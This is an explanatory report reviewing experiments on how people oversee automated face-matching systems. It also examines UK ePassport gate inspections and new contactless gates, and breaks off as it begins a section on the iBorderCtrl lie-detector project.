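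A label may also change how alike two faces look. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a suspect with several candidates. Randomly assigned confidence scores changed how similar people thought the candidates looked to the suspect, but not which candidate they picked.

### From the laboratory to the passport gate

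None of these experiments tested border officers. The participants were students and paid volunteers who looked at photographs, with no traveller to question and nothing at stake if they let an impostor through. Some differences from real work probably make the experiments understate the labels' effect. Mueller and colleagues note that the labels in Kent were wrong so often that people may have been discouraged from relying on them. Howard and colleagues let volunteers take as long as they liked, while travel staff have seconds. An operator may also have to monitor up to seven gates at once, according to the Frontex guidelines that Fysh and Bindemann cite.

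An officer's ability to correct an error also depends on the kind of error. The Kent and Maryland researchers put wrong labels on pairs without regard to whether a real system would have got them wrong. Barragan and colleagues say that none of their pairs would have fooled a modern commercial system. Real false acceptances involve close lookalikes, and Edakoth and colleagues found that people have more trouble telling these apart. But a false rejection may have an obvious cause, such as poor lighting or a mask, and an officer who can see it may find it easier to overrule the gate than these experiments suggest.

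The worst results in the laboratory came from mismatches labelled "same". At a border, such a mismatch is an impostor whom the gate has accepted. An officer who sees only referrals will not normally meet him, so these results apply to an officer who reviews every case or watches the gates' results on a monitor. For travellers at the referral desk, the gate has usually returned "different" or no answer. A "different" verdict makes people more cautious, so it should help the officer catch impostors but also lead her to hold more genuine travellers.

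This effect may be fairly small. A "different" label raised the criterion by 0.11 in Maryland and about 0.13 in Kent, compared with no verdict. In the earlier illustration, about 5,000 genuine travellers and ten impostors go to an officer with the error rates from the live test in Sydney. If her criterion rose by 0.11, she would hold about 70 more genuine travellers and let in an average of 1.2 impostors instead of 1.4.

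Experience could push her the other way. Howard and colleagues warn that people may get into the habit of explaining away and overruling a system's rejections when most of them have an innocent explanation. Their volunteers judged only 12 pairs each, so they had no chance to form such a habit.

### Changing what the officer sees, and when

The two explanations call for different remedies. If officers have stopped looking at the faces, an agency could give each of them fewer gates to watch or require a minimum viewing time. If a label mainly moves the criterion, looking longer will help less, and the agency has to change what the officer knows about the verdict or when she learns it. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion has changed, and some remedies that work for that would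 fail if the inspectors had become less able to see the faults.

One option is to tell officers how often the system is wrong. In a second experiment with 497 people, Barragan and colleagues told some participants that the software was right 65% of the time and others that it was right 95% of the time. It was actually right half the time. With masked faces, the label moved the criterion by 0.16 in the 65% group and 0.25 in the 95% group, compared with 0.45 in the first experiment, where participants received no accuracy figure.

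This is encouraging, but only the 65% figure made the shift reliably smaller than 0.45, and a modern passport gate is much more accurate than 65%. People told either figure were also no better at the task overall. Truthfully telling officers that a gate is right more than 99% of the time might even lead them to rely on it more.

Another option is to show the system's similarity score, so that the officer can see when a result was close to the threshold. Mueller and colleagues found that people were less inclined to answer "same" when they saw a score than when they saw only the system's decision, though they were no better at telling faces apart.

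An agency could also hide the verdict until the officer has recorded her own answer. This would address both explanations, because she would have to look at the faces and have no label to rely on. But it works only if her first answer counts. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people answered first, then saw a verdict and could change their answers. When the verdict was wrong, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones.

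Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a stricter version in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. They used 10 existing datasets to calculate how this would compare with showing people the AI's advice. The datasets covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines, but not face matching. The separate judgements were more accurate in all 10, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person had to decide between 22% and 49% of the cases, which would be expensive at a busy border.

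The gain came from cases where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, separate judgements were about 12 points less accurate than those of people who saw its advice. Cases that were hard for the AI were often hard for people too, so the first person might make the same mistake, and no second person would then review the case. When the first person disagreed with a wrong answer from the AI, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People who reached the right answer themselves before seeing the AI's advice kept their answer 80% of the time. An agency that keeps the two judgements separate could therefore make fewer errors overall but correct fewer of the AI's errors.

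## Whether a person paired with an accurate system beats the system alone

In the Kent and Maryland experiments, between a fifth and a half of the labels were wrong, so participants had many errors to correct. A good face-matching system makes far fewer. If an officer reviewing its results reverses more right answers than wrong ones, the final decisions will be less accurate than the system's own.

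### Five experiments with an accurate system

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested this with volunteers living in the United Kingdom. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84. Half of the pairs were mismatches. In the second round, most participants saw a computer's answer below each pair, while a control group got no help.

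The researchers took the computer's answers from real face-matching software. Because the software had classified all 168 pairs correctly, they reversed its answer on a few of them, usually those whose scores were closest to the threshold. They asked participants to correct any of the computer's answers that seemed wrong, and in four of the five experiments also told them exactly how accurate the computer was.

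| Accuracy of the computer alone | What was particular to the group | People alone | People with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Saw "same" or "different" | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Also saw a similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Knew the computer's accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Did not know its accuracy | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Computer wrong on the pairs people find easiest | 75.3% | 82.9% |
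| 90.5% | Computer wrong on the pairs people find hardest | 76.5% | 83.1% |

The computer's help raised accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points, while the control groups did not improve. But all six groups were 7 to 14 points less accurate than the computer would have been alone. Two other groups worked with a computer that was right only 54.8% of the time. Their accuracy did not fall, even when nobody had told them how inaccurate it was, so they were not following its answers blindly.

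Most of the shortfall came from people overruling the computer when it was right. In the first experiment, the computer was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, and people judged about 70 correctly on average. Someone who scored 70 must have rejected 12 of the computer's right answers if they corrected neither error, or 14 if they corrected both. Disuse therefore caused far more errors than automation bias could have, since the computer gave only two wrong answers to follow.

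People also followed the computer's wrong answers. In the same experiment, accuracy fell by 15 points on mismatched pairs that the computer wrongly labeled "same" and by 5 points on matching pairs that it wrongly labeled "different", though only two pairs of each kind were mislabeled.

In the last experiment, one group's computer made its errors on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock expected this group to catch the errors and beat the computer. The group did not beat it, and gained no more from the help than the group whose computer failed on the hardest pairs. Seeing the computer's wrong answer lowered people's accuracy on the easy pairs, though by less than on the hard ones. The group's final accuracy was so low that its members must also have overruled at least 8% of the computer's right answers.

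### Errors corrected and errors created

In the main experiment of *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 Americans judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with a system that was right on 38 of them. They scored 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system, less than the 95% the system would have scored by itself. From the published averages, we estimate that the average participant corrected about 1.1 of the system's two errors (56%) and overturned about 2.6 of its 38 right answers (6.8%).

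Suppose a system is 99% accurate and an officer reviews 10,000 of its results, of which 100 are wrong and 9,900 are right. The first row of the table uses the rates from the experiment, and the other rows use rates invented for comparison.

| Share of errors she corrects | Share of right results she overturns | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors at the end | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
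| 56% | 6.8% | 56 | 673 | 717 | 92.8% |
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 515 | 94.9% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 80 | 50 | 70 | 99.3% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 90 | 99.1% |

At the experiment's rates, review would leave about seven times as many errors as the system made. An officer who corrects 56% of the errors would break even only if she overturned no more than 56 of the 9,900 correct results, or about one in 177. If the system were 99.9% accurate, she could overturn only five or six. Leaving correct results alone matters more here than finding errors. An officer who finds only a fifth of the errors but almost never overturns a correct result does more good than one who finds four-fifths and overturns one correct result in 20.

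The 6.8% figure is probably too high for a border, because face-matching tests use deliberately difficult pairs and most travellers look reasonably like their passport photos. But it is not absurdly high, since the officers in Sydney wrongly rejected 6% of genuine photographs that were only days old.

The table also assumes that the officer reviews every result and that all errors matter equally. It therefore does not apply to the referral desk, where nearly every result she sees is a false rejection.

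### Why a second opinion is not independent

An officer who misjudges one face in ten when working alone will recognise nine in ten of the system's errors, provided her errors are unrelated to the system's. She will recognise fewer if she and the system tend to err on the same faces.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one experiment, 86 people judged pairs of faces before seeing a face-matching system's answers. The system, which was openly available software, was right on 92.5% of the pairs, and the researchers did not alter its errors. People misjudged about 11% of the pairs the system got right and 26% of those it got wrong. They were therefore more than twice as likely to be wrong on the pairs where a second opinion was most needed, though they still judged about three-quarters of those pairs correctly.

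Carragher and Hancock found the same tendency when they compared the software's similarity scores with the unaided answers of 383 people. Genuine pairs with lower scores misled more people. The correlation between a pair's score and the share of people who answered correctly was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For mismatched pairs the correlation was −0.27, so those with higher scores were only slightly more likely to fool people.

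The weaker link for mismatches should help in catching impostors. It fits David White's remark that people and algorithms can each reject pairs that the other would accept. White, who led the Sydney passport studies, made the remark in a talk covered in Biometric Update's *Hire the right people to be in the facial recognition loop*.

Seeing the system's answer may make officers less able to correct its errors than finding the same pairs difficult does. Carragher and colleagues' participants, working alone, judged 82% of all pairs correctly and 78% of the pairs that the system got wrong. When the screen showed the system's wrong answer, accuracy on those pairs fell to 56%.

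### Trust, rare mismatches and time pressure

Before the second round, Carragher and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the system to help them. The 130 who said yes improved by a median of 10 points with its help, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who said no. But the trusting group corrected an average of only 1.06 of the system's two errors, while the distrustful group corrected 1.33. An agency that encourages officers to trust an accurate system may therefore get fewer errors in total, but officers who correct fewer of the system's errors.

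Participants seem to have expected to do worse with the system's help than the system would do alone. They knew it was right 95% of the time, yet on average they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 expected to beat it, but 74 equalled or beat it, and 15 of those made no mistakes.

Of the 37 people who scored exactly 95%, eight accepted every answer the system gave, and another eight corrected both of its errors but overturned two right answers. An agency that looked only at total accuracy could not tell an officer who never overrules the system from one who corrects its errors but introduces as many new ones.

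Mueller and colleagues made the task more like border work. They used 160 pairs of male faces, chosen to reflect London's ethnic mix, and only 16 of the pairs were mismatches. The software judged all 160 correctly, and the researchers did not add any errors. They told the 110 participants that about a tenth of the pairs would be mismatches and that the software had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Participants judged each pair first on their own and then with the software's result.

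The software made no errors, so anyone who always copied it would have scored 100%, but nobody did. Accuracy improved, but people often overruled the software and were wrong every time they did. How much people said they trusted artificial intelligence was unrelated to how well they used the result. The experiment shows how much harm overruling can do, but it cannot show whether people would have caught a real mistake, because the software made none.

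Border officers also work under time pressure. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, each pair of faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time. Their final accuracy was 77.6% with two seconds to look and 79.8% with ten, which was still more than 12 points below the system's.

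People given two seconds changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs, compared with 14.8% for those given ten, so haste made them rely on the system more. Hua and colleagues also expected haste to make people accept more of the system's errors. The results leaned that way, but each condition had only two wrong verdicts, so the difference could be due to chance. Confidence made a clearer difference. When the system was wrong, people gave up a correct answer on 33% of the pairs where they had been guessing and 7% of those where they had felt certain.

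In one experiment from a companion study, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 students used the same software, described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The description made no reliable difference to their results. In another experiment, 78 people judged sets of pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches. Overall accuracy did not reliably change, though people were more inclined to answer "same" when mismatches were rare. The rarest condition contained only two mismatches, so it provides little evidence about impostors.

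### Showing a score instead of a verdict

Because a system's errors tend to lie near its threshold, an officer who sees the similarity score could follow the system when the score is far from the threshold and look harder when it is close. Mueller and colleagues found that people who saw a score became more confident when it was far from the threshold, while those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more confident about all pairs alike. But as the last section noted, seeing the score did not make people better at telling faces apart.

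Adding a score to the system's verdict has helped little. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, the group with scores did slightly better than the group without, but the difference could be due to chance. In the companion study by Kokje and colleagues, 75 people gained 1.13 percentage points from the score, all of it on pairs that the system had judged correctly. When the system was wrong, people with the score did no better at correcting it and felt surer of their answers.

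### Letting the officer judge first

Hua and colleagues always showed people the system's answer after they gave their own first answer. Kokje and colleagues tried two other versions. In the first, 80 people could ask for the system's answer. They asked on about 27% of pairs and did no better than when they always saw it.

In the second version, people answered first and saw the system's answer only if it differed from their own, and they could then change their minds. They got 93.17% correct, slightly more than the 92.5% for the system alone, but they were not reliably more accurate than when they saw every answer from the start.

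The published breakdown shows where the lead came from. The system made 75 errors in every 1,000 results. People who saw only disagreements corrected about 47 of these and overturned about 40 right answers. People who saw every answer from the start corrected more errors, about 54, but overturned about 56 right answers. Showing people only disagreements let more of the system's errors through because nothing prompted a second look when the person had made the same mistake. Berger and colleagues found a similar trade-off.

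The lead also depended on the system being fairly inaccurate. At the same rates of correcting errors and overruling correct results, this arrangement would improve only a system that was wrong more than about 6.5% of the time. With a system that was 99% accurate, it would correct about 62 errors in every 10,000 results and introduce about 430 new ones.

### Sending only borderline cases

An agency could instead set two thresholds. The system would decide cases with clearly high or low scores, and an officer would decide those in between. White told his audience about a study he had worked on, which found such a band of scores where human judgement could improve accuracy. In the most recent test, about 2 to 2.5% of checks fell inside this band.

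This approach is more likely to reduce errors because the officer reviews a small set of results that contains many of them. Suppose that 250 of the 10,000 results are borderline and that 60 of the system's 100 errors are among them. An officer who corrects 56% of those errors and overturns 6.8% of the 190 right results would remove about 34 errors and add 13. She could overturn as many as 33 right results and still reduce the total number of errors. Borderline faces are hard for people too, so her real rates would probably be worse than in the experiment, but she could make mistakes at a much higher rate than an officer who reviews everything and still improve on the system alone.

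The figure of 60 is a guess. The band probably contains many errors, since most of the wrong verdicts in the companion study by Kokje and colleagues had scores close to the threshold. Those researchers proposed the approach as a promising strategy but did not test it. Its drawback is that the officer never sees errors the system makes with a confident score.

### Averaging two independent judgements

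Researchers can also combine a person's judgement with the system's by calculation, so that neither overrules the other. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, did this with existing test results from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners. Each person had rated pairs of faces from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people). The software had calculated a distance *s* between the two faces in each pair, which the researchers converted to the range of the human ratings:

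*ŝ* = (*s* − *s*<sub>min</sub>) / (*s*<sub>max</sub> − *s*<sub>min</sub>) × (*h*<sub>max</sub> − *h*<sub>min</sub>) + *h*<sub>min</sub>.

Here *h*<sub>min</sub> and *h*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest human ratings. The researchers then averaged *ŝ* with the person's rating. Suppose an officer rates a pair 4, meaning she thinks the faces are different but is not sure. If the software's converted score is 1.4, the average is 2.7, which still leans towards "same". If the score is 2.8, the average is 3.4, which leans towards "different". Her unsure rating therefore changes the software's result only when its score is near the middle of the scale.

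Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by how reliably a person or program rated genuine pairs as more alike than mismatched ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The software alone scored 0.947. Averaging its scores with one person's ratings gave a higher accuracy on average, 0.962, but for about a quarter of the people the combined accuracy was lower than the software's alone, and the lowest was 0.874.

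Only people whose own accuracy was close to the software's helped, though they could be up to 0.092 less accurate than it. When the researchers averaged only these people's ratings and used the software alone in place of everyone else, the result rose to 0.969.

This is the best evidence that a person can improve the accuracy of a system that is more accurate than she is. But the researchers chose the cut-off of 0.092 because it worked best on the same data. On a second test, with 184 people, the best cut-off was 0.188. Averaging everyone's ratings on that test gave a mean of 0.944, below the software's 0.958. An agency would have to work out a cut-off for its own staff and system, and again whenever it updated the software.

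The software in the main test was also an old model from 2015. Carragher and Hancock's newer software judged every pair from the same test correctly, so a human partner could not have improved on it. Averaging may therefore help only with harder images, such as a poorly lit face or an old photograph. Carragher and Hancock recommend more research on averaging. They add that the officer would still need a way to flag an outrageous error, because a wrong score given with high confidence could outweigh her rating.

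### Choosing the reviewers

Some people beat the system, so an agency might try to find them. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, the 74 people who equalled or beat it averaged 85.7% when working alone, compared with 79.2% for the rest. Mueller and colleagues also found that people who were better at the task unaided made better use of the software. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, however, people's skill did not predict how much they gained from the computer.

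An agency could not just ask officers how good they are, because in Carragher and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence in their own ability was not reliably related to their accuracy. A perfect score with the system is also weak evidence of ability, because there were only two errors to correct. If everyone had a 56% chance of correcting each one, nearly a third of people would correct both by luck.

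None of these experiments selected people using one test and then checked whether they still beat the system on new faces. Selecting able reviewers is sensible and has some support, but its effect on oversight is unproven. It would also have to work despite the day-to-day variation in people's scores that Lander and colleagues described.

### Errors that are obvious to a person

Besides average accuracy, another reason to keep a person in the process is that even very good software can make mistakes that almost anyone would notice. The companion study by Kokje and colleagues cites earlier research in which high-performing algorithms matched faces of people of different sexes or races. An officer needs no special skill with faces to see that such a match is wrong.

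There is some experimental evidence that people catch such errors. To check that participants were paying attention, Kokje and colleagues included pairs of a man and a woman that the system labelled a match. In the experiment where the system's answer was always on the screen, each of the 80 participants saw four of these pairs, and only two people missed two or more, the threshold for exclusion. The test was short and offered a bonus to the best performers, so it is weak evidence of how officers would perform at the end of a long shift.

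Mueller and colleagues suggest that people might do best to overrule obvious errors and defer to the system when they are unsure. An officer who did this would get results like those in the last row of the earlier table, finding few errors but creating hardly any. This is still a proposal, and Carragher and Hancock's participants did not behave that way when the computer got easy pairs wrong.

A person might also notice a presentation attack, in which someone tries to fool the camera with a mask, a printed photograph or a face on a phone screen. Face-matching software may match the image to the passport, while an officer standing nearby can see that the traveller is holding up a phone. The experiments described here did not test this, because participants saw only photographs. The officer can catch either kind of error only by watching the traveller go through the gate.

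## Officers supervising passport gates at British airports

At British airports, an officer watches travellers go through the gates, usually on a screen. Border Force, the Home Office agency that runs passport control, had 293 gates at 21 British ports in 2023. Its procedures give officers three roles at the gates. David Neal, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), examined this arrangement twice. Neal (2022), in *An inspection of ePassport gates*, relied mainly on documents and video interviews with staff, because the pandemic kept inspectors away from airports. Neal (2024), in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*, reports what inspectors saw in May 2023, when they spent a day at each of Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted. On several points, their observations differed from what staff had told them earlier.

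### One crossing and three officers

A traveller first joins a queue, where a roving officer may stop her, ask questions or look at her passport. At the gate, she puts the passport on a reader. The gate reads the printed page and the chip, and checks that the document is genuine. It photographs her, compares her face with the picture on the chip, and tests whether someone is trying to fool the camera. It also checks government watchlists for her details. The gate opens if she passes every test; otherwise she goes to a desk where a referrals officer deals with her in person. A monitoring officer follows the gates on live video and can refuse a traveller whom the gate would have let through.

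| Officer | Whom she sees | Errors she could catch | Errors she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roving | Travellers who have not yet reached a gate | Impostors, damaged passports and children at risk, if something looks wrong | Anything that goes wrong at the gate |
| Monitoring | Everyone in up to ten gates, on video | Two people entering together, a jammed door, an ineligible traveller | An impostor whose face the software has accepted |
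| Referrals | Travellers whom the gates have refused | False rejections and mistaken alerts | Any false acceptance |

At larger airports, the monitoring officer's main tasks are to make sure that people enter one at a time, deal with watchlist matches and report faults. They do not include comparing faces with passport photographs. Under Border Force's procedures, she is more than a "machine minder" and has the same duties as an officer at a desk in areas such as child protection and counter-terrorism. But in 2017 Border Force doubled the number of gates she watches from five to ten, after automating many of her decisions. Its evaluation described this as "doing less with each gate". The Frontex guidelines that Fysh and Bindemann cite allow up to seven gates.

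Experiments in Kent simulated the supervision of passport gates, but the students taking part looked at only one pair of faces at a time. An officer with ten gates on her screen is much less likely to notice that a traveller's face doesn't match the passport photo.

### What inspectors saw in May 2023

Border Force recommends that a monitoring officer work for no more than 30 minutes without a break when passengers arrive continuously, and never for more than an hour. Frontex also recommends 30 minutes, with longer periods when traffic is light. Officers told Neal's first inspection that they had worked for up to three hours. One said they still felt effective after three or four hours, while another found it hard to concentrate after two.

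The Home Office accepted Neal's recommendation to enforce the one-hour limit, reissued its instructions and considered the matter closed. In 2023, Neal's inspectors saw officers at Stansted supervise the gates for an hour and 45 minutes, and an officer at Luton reported doing so for almost two hours. Neither inspection measured whether officers missed more as time went on, so the harm from these long spells is likely but unproven.

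Border Force also recommends at least two roving officers where there are more than ten gates. Staff at Stansted had told inspectors during the first inspection that they always had two when 20 or more gates were open. When inspectors visited, 30 gates were open with one roving officer. Managers there confirmed that the gates sometimes ran without a roving officer.

The roving officers whom inspectors watched spent much of their time managing queues and answering passengers' questions. At Heathrow and Luton, more than half of them were seasonal staff, who had limited training. One roving officer at Heathrow did not speak to a single passenger in 20 minutes and told inspectors that the monitoring officer would pick up children travelling alone, although at a terminal of that size this was the roving officer's job. Several officers around a gate add little protection if each assumes that another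 is checking.

Officers also need to reach each other quickly. If a roving officer becomes suspicious of someone about to enter a gate, the monitoring officer has only seconds to stop that person. At Heathrow, neither officer had a radio, so they shouted or waved. At Stansted, three monitoring officers shared one radio. When a referrals officer at Heathrow had to leave their desk to deal with an alert, a colleague called for a manager on a mobile phone. The manager took eight minutes to arrive.

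Most passport desks also have impostor detection equipment, a camera with face-recognition software that helps an officer decide whether a passport belongs to the person presenting it. Referrals officers told inspectors during the first inspection that they used it regularly. In 2023, inspectors did not see anyone use it at any of the three airports. Three short visits are too few to establish how often officers use it in general, and many of the travellers at the desks had been stopped for reasons unrelated to their faces. But passport officers in Sydney accepted about one in seven false photographs when judging by eye, so officers who don't use the equipment could be missing impostors.

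Inspectors also saw officers do the job well. When a gate's exit doors stuck open at Stansted, a monitoring officer noticed at once, stopped the passenger walking through, and made sure the gate had properly cleared the last person to leave. The officer had to leave the monitoring desk to do this, which the guidance advises against. A roving officer elsewhere found that a passport had pages missing and sent its holder to a forgery specialist. Another arranged for 35 schoolchildren and two teachers to go through so that the children stayed accompanied. At Luton, the monitoring and roving officers had radios and worked well together.

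These examples support having people at the gates, but they all involve problems that an attentive person could see or find by looking at a passport. No officer in these examples recognised an impostor whose face the software had accepted.

The Home Office (2024) accepted five of Neal's six new recommendations and part of the sixth, on radios. It had rejected the earlier recommendation on roving officers and left the decision to local managers. This time it agreed that local managers would work towards the one-hour limit and the second roving officer, "bearing in mind the need to maintain business delivery". That qualification matters because managers are most tempted to move an officer elsewhere during the busiest periods.

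### How many impostors get through

Neither inspection gives a number for impostors accepted by the gates. The closest figure is for "control breaches", in which a gate lets a passenger through in error. The Home Office gave Neal records of 60 since 2018, most caused by gate failures. One officer said that, very rarely, people travelling with their family get through on a relative's passport by accident, and that staff bring them back if they notice.

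Sixty breaches is a small number compared with the tens of millions of people who use the gates each year, but it includes only those that somebody noticed. An impostor who has fooled the gate will not report the error, whereas a family that has mixed up its passports may realise the mistake and say so.

The Home Office did not give inspectors the error rates of the software then in use, but it promised in a document they saw that new software would reject fewer than 0.1% of genuine travellers. The document put false acceptances at "around 0.01% (1 in 100,000 imposter attempts)", but 0.01% is one in 10,000, so one figure must be wrong. Either rate would be a large improvement on the 0.1% that Frontex had projected.

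Even a correct false acceptance rate might understate the risk from a determined impostor. Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) explain that these rates are normally based on "passive" attempts, roughly those by people who make no effort to resemble the passport holder. A man who borrows his cousin's passport because they look alike has a better chance of being accepted than those people do.

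Fewer false rejections should make the referrals officer's job easier. The gates' supplier, Vision-Box, said more than 58 million travellers used them in 2019. Suppose one in 100,000 was an impostor and the gates stopped nearly all of these 580 people. If the gates rejected 5% of genuine travellers, the lower end of Frontex's projection, referrals officers would see about 2.9 million false rejections a year and one impostor for every 5,000 of them. If the gates rejected only 0.1%, officers would see 58,000 false rejections and one impostor for every 100. The impostor rate is invented, but the ratio would improve fifty-fold at any other rate too. The low-prevalence effect should also weaken, so officers might catch a larger share of the impostors sent to them.

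### Correcting a case and correcting a system

The gates also send people to the referrals desk for reasons unrelated to face matching. After Britain left the European Union, EU citizens living there could apply for settled status, which lets them stay and use the gates. Some obtained it only after an earlier application was unsuccessful. Neal's inspectors found that the gates still referred some of these people because the earlier application remained on Home Office systems.

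An officer at the desk had to question each traveller the gate refused, and often detain them briefly, while making further enquiries. The officer could then confirm the traveller's status and let them in. This corrected the error on that occasion but did not remove the old entry, so the gate could refuse the same person again after their next trip abroad. Someone who flew home six times a year could be wrongly stopped on every trip and need an officer to let them in each time.

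Correcting a case means changing the outcome for the traveller at the desk, while correcting the system means changing whatever caused the wrong result, such as a record, a threshold or the software. An officer may correct every case that reaches her and still leave the system producing the same errors. An agency that counts only how many travellers its officers rightly release could mistake an increase in bad records for a successful second check.

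Managers at Stansted said that their casework had increased by 400% since Britain left the EU, and that most of it began with referrals from the gates. This casework included people whose applications the Home Office had properly refused, as well as people with out-of-date records. Better figures were hard to get because a new computer system, Border Crossing, had replaced one that gave managers a breakdown of referrals by reason. Border Crossing showed the referrals officer a code for each traveller's rejection but gave managers only the totals, so they could not see how often each reason occurred.

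The Home Office said in its response that it had introduced more detailed reports for local teams. It did not mention deleting the old records, though Neal's six recommendations had not directly included this. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK*, reports that Border Force told staff in October 2025 how to correct the system from the desk by removing outdated immigration history that was causing unnecessary stops. Officers still complained repeatedly about such stops, and inspectors concluded that few of them seemed to know about the process.

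Face matching raises the same problem, since research mentioned in Neal's first inspection suggests that these systems may wrongly reject people of colour more often than others. A referrals officer can let each of these travellers in, but the next one will have the same trouble until the Home Office changes the software or its threshold. At the time of that inspection, the Home Office had not changed the software since 2013, but planned to replace it with a version developed using more diverse faces.

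Stale records may also weaken the search for impostors. Border Force tells referrals officers to always assume that a traveller may be an impostor, because face-matching failures can account for up to 75% of rejections. That is hard to keep in mind when person after person just has an old application on file. Inspectors thought this might explain why nobody was using the impostor detection equipment. Even an error that an officer can easily correct takes up her time and attention, which makes her more likely to miss a rarer one.

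### The case for the gates

Officials argue that the gates improve security by letting officers spend less time on low-risk travellers. The Home Office's *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022) says that they leave trained officers free to focus on areas of risk, and that they are only one of several controls, which also include visa requirements for some nationalities. The gates also save time. In the first week after seven more nationalities, including Americans and Japanese, gained access to them in 2019, queues exceeded the official limit half as often as in the same week a year earlier. Several officers told Neal that they could not cope without the gates.

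The face-matching research also supports the gates, since replacing one with an officer at a desk might well let more impostors through. Gates compare less well with officers when the danger lies in a person's reason for travelling, because passengers aren't questioned at a gate. Tuckett found that in 53% of refusals with a recorded reason, officers were not satisfied that the person was a genuine visitor. Officers usually have to talk to someone to reach that view.

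An internal Home Office draft from 2020 listed fewer refusals and fewer counter-terrorism referrals among the consequences of admitting the seven nationalities to the gates. This could mean that officers had been stopping people without good reason, or that the gates were letting through people an officer would have stopped. The Home Office told Neal it would study the causes after the pandemic. In its response, it said it had no current evidence that these travellers posed an increased risk to immigration control.

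An airport can close the gates for particular flights so that officers see some of the passengers the gates might wrongly accept. Officers at Glasgow did this for flights they considered high-risk, examining every passenger. They told inspectors that they had identified potential victims of modern slavery this way. Closing the gates takes staff time and lengthens queues, so an airport can do it only for a few flights.

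Sending a traveller to an officer does not guarantee a careful examination. Border Force staff told Tuckett's inspectors that managers had pressed them to admit passengers they wanted to examine further, to keep queues short. Of the 514 staff who answered a survey question about feedback, 68% said they had received none on their refusals work in the previous six months. Without feedback, officers have little chance to learn which of their suspicions were right. However, the inspectors found no evidence that officers were refusing people inappropriately.

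### Gates that do not need a passport

On 6 October 2026, Border Force began introducing gates that can let travellers in without reading their passports. Lewis Silkin's *Contactless EGates* (2026) reports that British citizens at East Midlands Airport were the first to use them, and that Border Force plans to upgrade all its airport gates by early 2027. The traveller looks at a camera, and the gate opens once the system has identified her and checked her details. Officials say this is up to 25% faster.

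The older gates check whether a face matches the photograph in one passport. The new ones compare the face with a gallery of British passengers expected that day, according to UKNIP's *Brits to use facial recognition instead of scanning passports*. Phil Douglas, the head of Border Force, described this as a "one in tens of thousands check". If the system does not recognise the traveller, she puts her passport on the reader as before, and if that fails too, she goes to an officer.

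Searching a gallery gives the software many more chances to make a false match. If *p* is the chance that it wrongly matches two different people and *N* is the number of photographs, the chance of at least one false match for someone who is not in the gallery is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>,

assuming that each comparison is independent. With 30,000 photographs and a *p* of one in a million, this is about 3%. With a *p* of one in 100,000, it is about 26%. These are illustrations, not error rates for the British gates, and most travellers will be in the gallery, where their own photograph should usually score highest. They do show why a gallery search needs a much stricter threshold than a comparison with one passport.

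With a strict threshold, the gate will fail to recognise more genuine travellers, but they can try the passport reader before they need an officer. This is sensible for false rejections but does not help with a false match, because the gate opens without the passport scan that might have revealed the mistake. The watchlist check could then also be for the wrong person.

Khaleej Times' *UAE-UK travel* (2026) reports that officers will continue to monitor the gates and that travellers must still carry their passports. A roving officer can therefore still ask to see a passport. Douglas expects the change to make officers "much more mobile" and free them to work on crime, child protection and drugs. He also wants almost everybody to use some kind of gate, according to Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*.

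When Tuckett's inspectors finished their work in early 2026, the Home Office had not decided what officers would do at a contactless border. The inspectors also found that the Home Office had not considered the effect of questioning fewer travellers. It replied that it was still analysing this. If fewer people reach a desk, the second check will depend more on roving officers. At Stansted in 2023, one roving officer was covering 30 gates alone.

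## iBorderCtrl, a lie detector whose results a border guard reviewed

The European research project iBorderCtrl planned to have a border guard meet every traveller, unlike passport gates, where most people never speak to an officer. The guard would see a computer's estimate of whether the traveller had lied and could overrule it, but to correct a wrong result, the guard would first have to recognise that it was wrong.

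The European Union paid for the whole project, which cost €4.5 million and ran from September 2016 to August 2019. According to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, the project's 13 partners included Manchester Metropolitan University, whose researchers developed the lie detector, and police or border forces from Hungary, Latvia and Poland. The pilots took place in Hungary, Latvia and Greece.

### An interview at home and a check at the border

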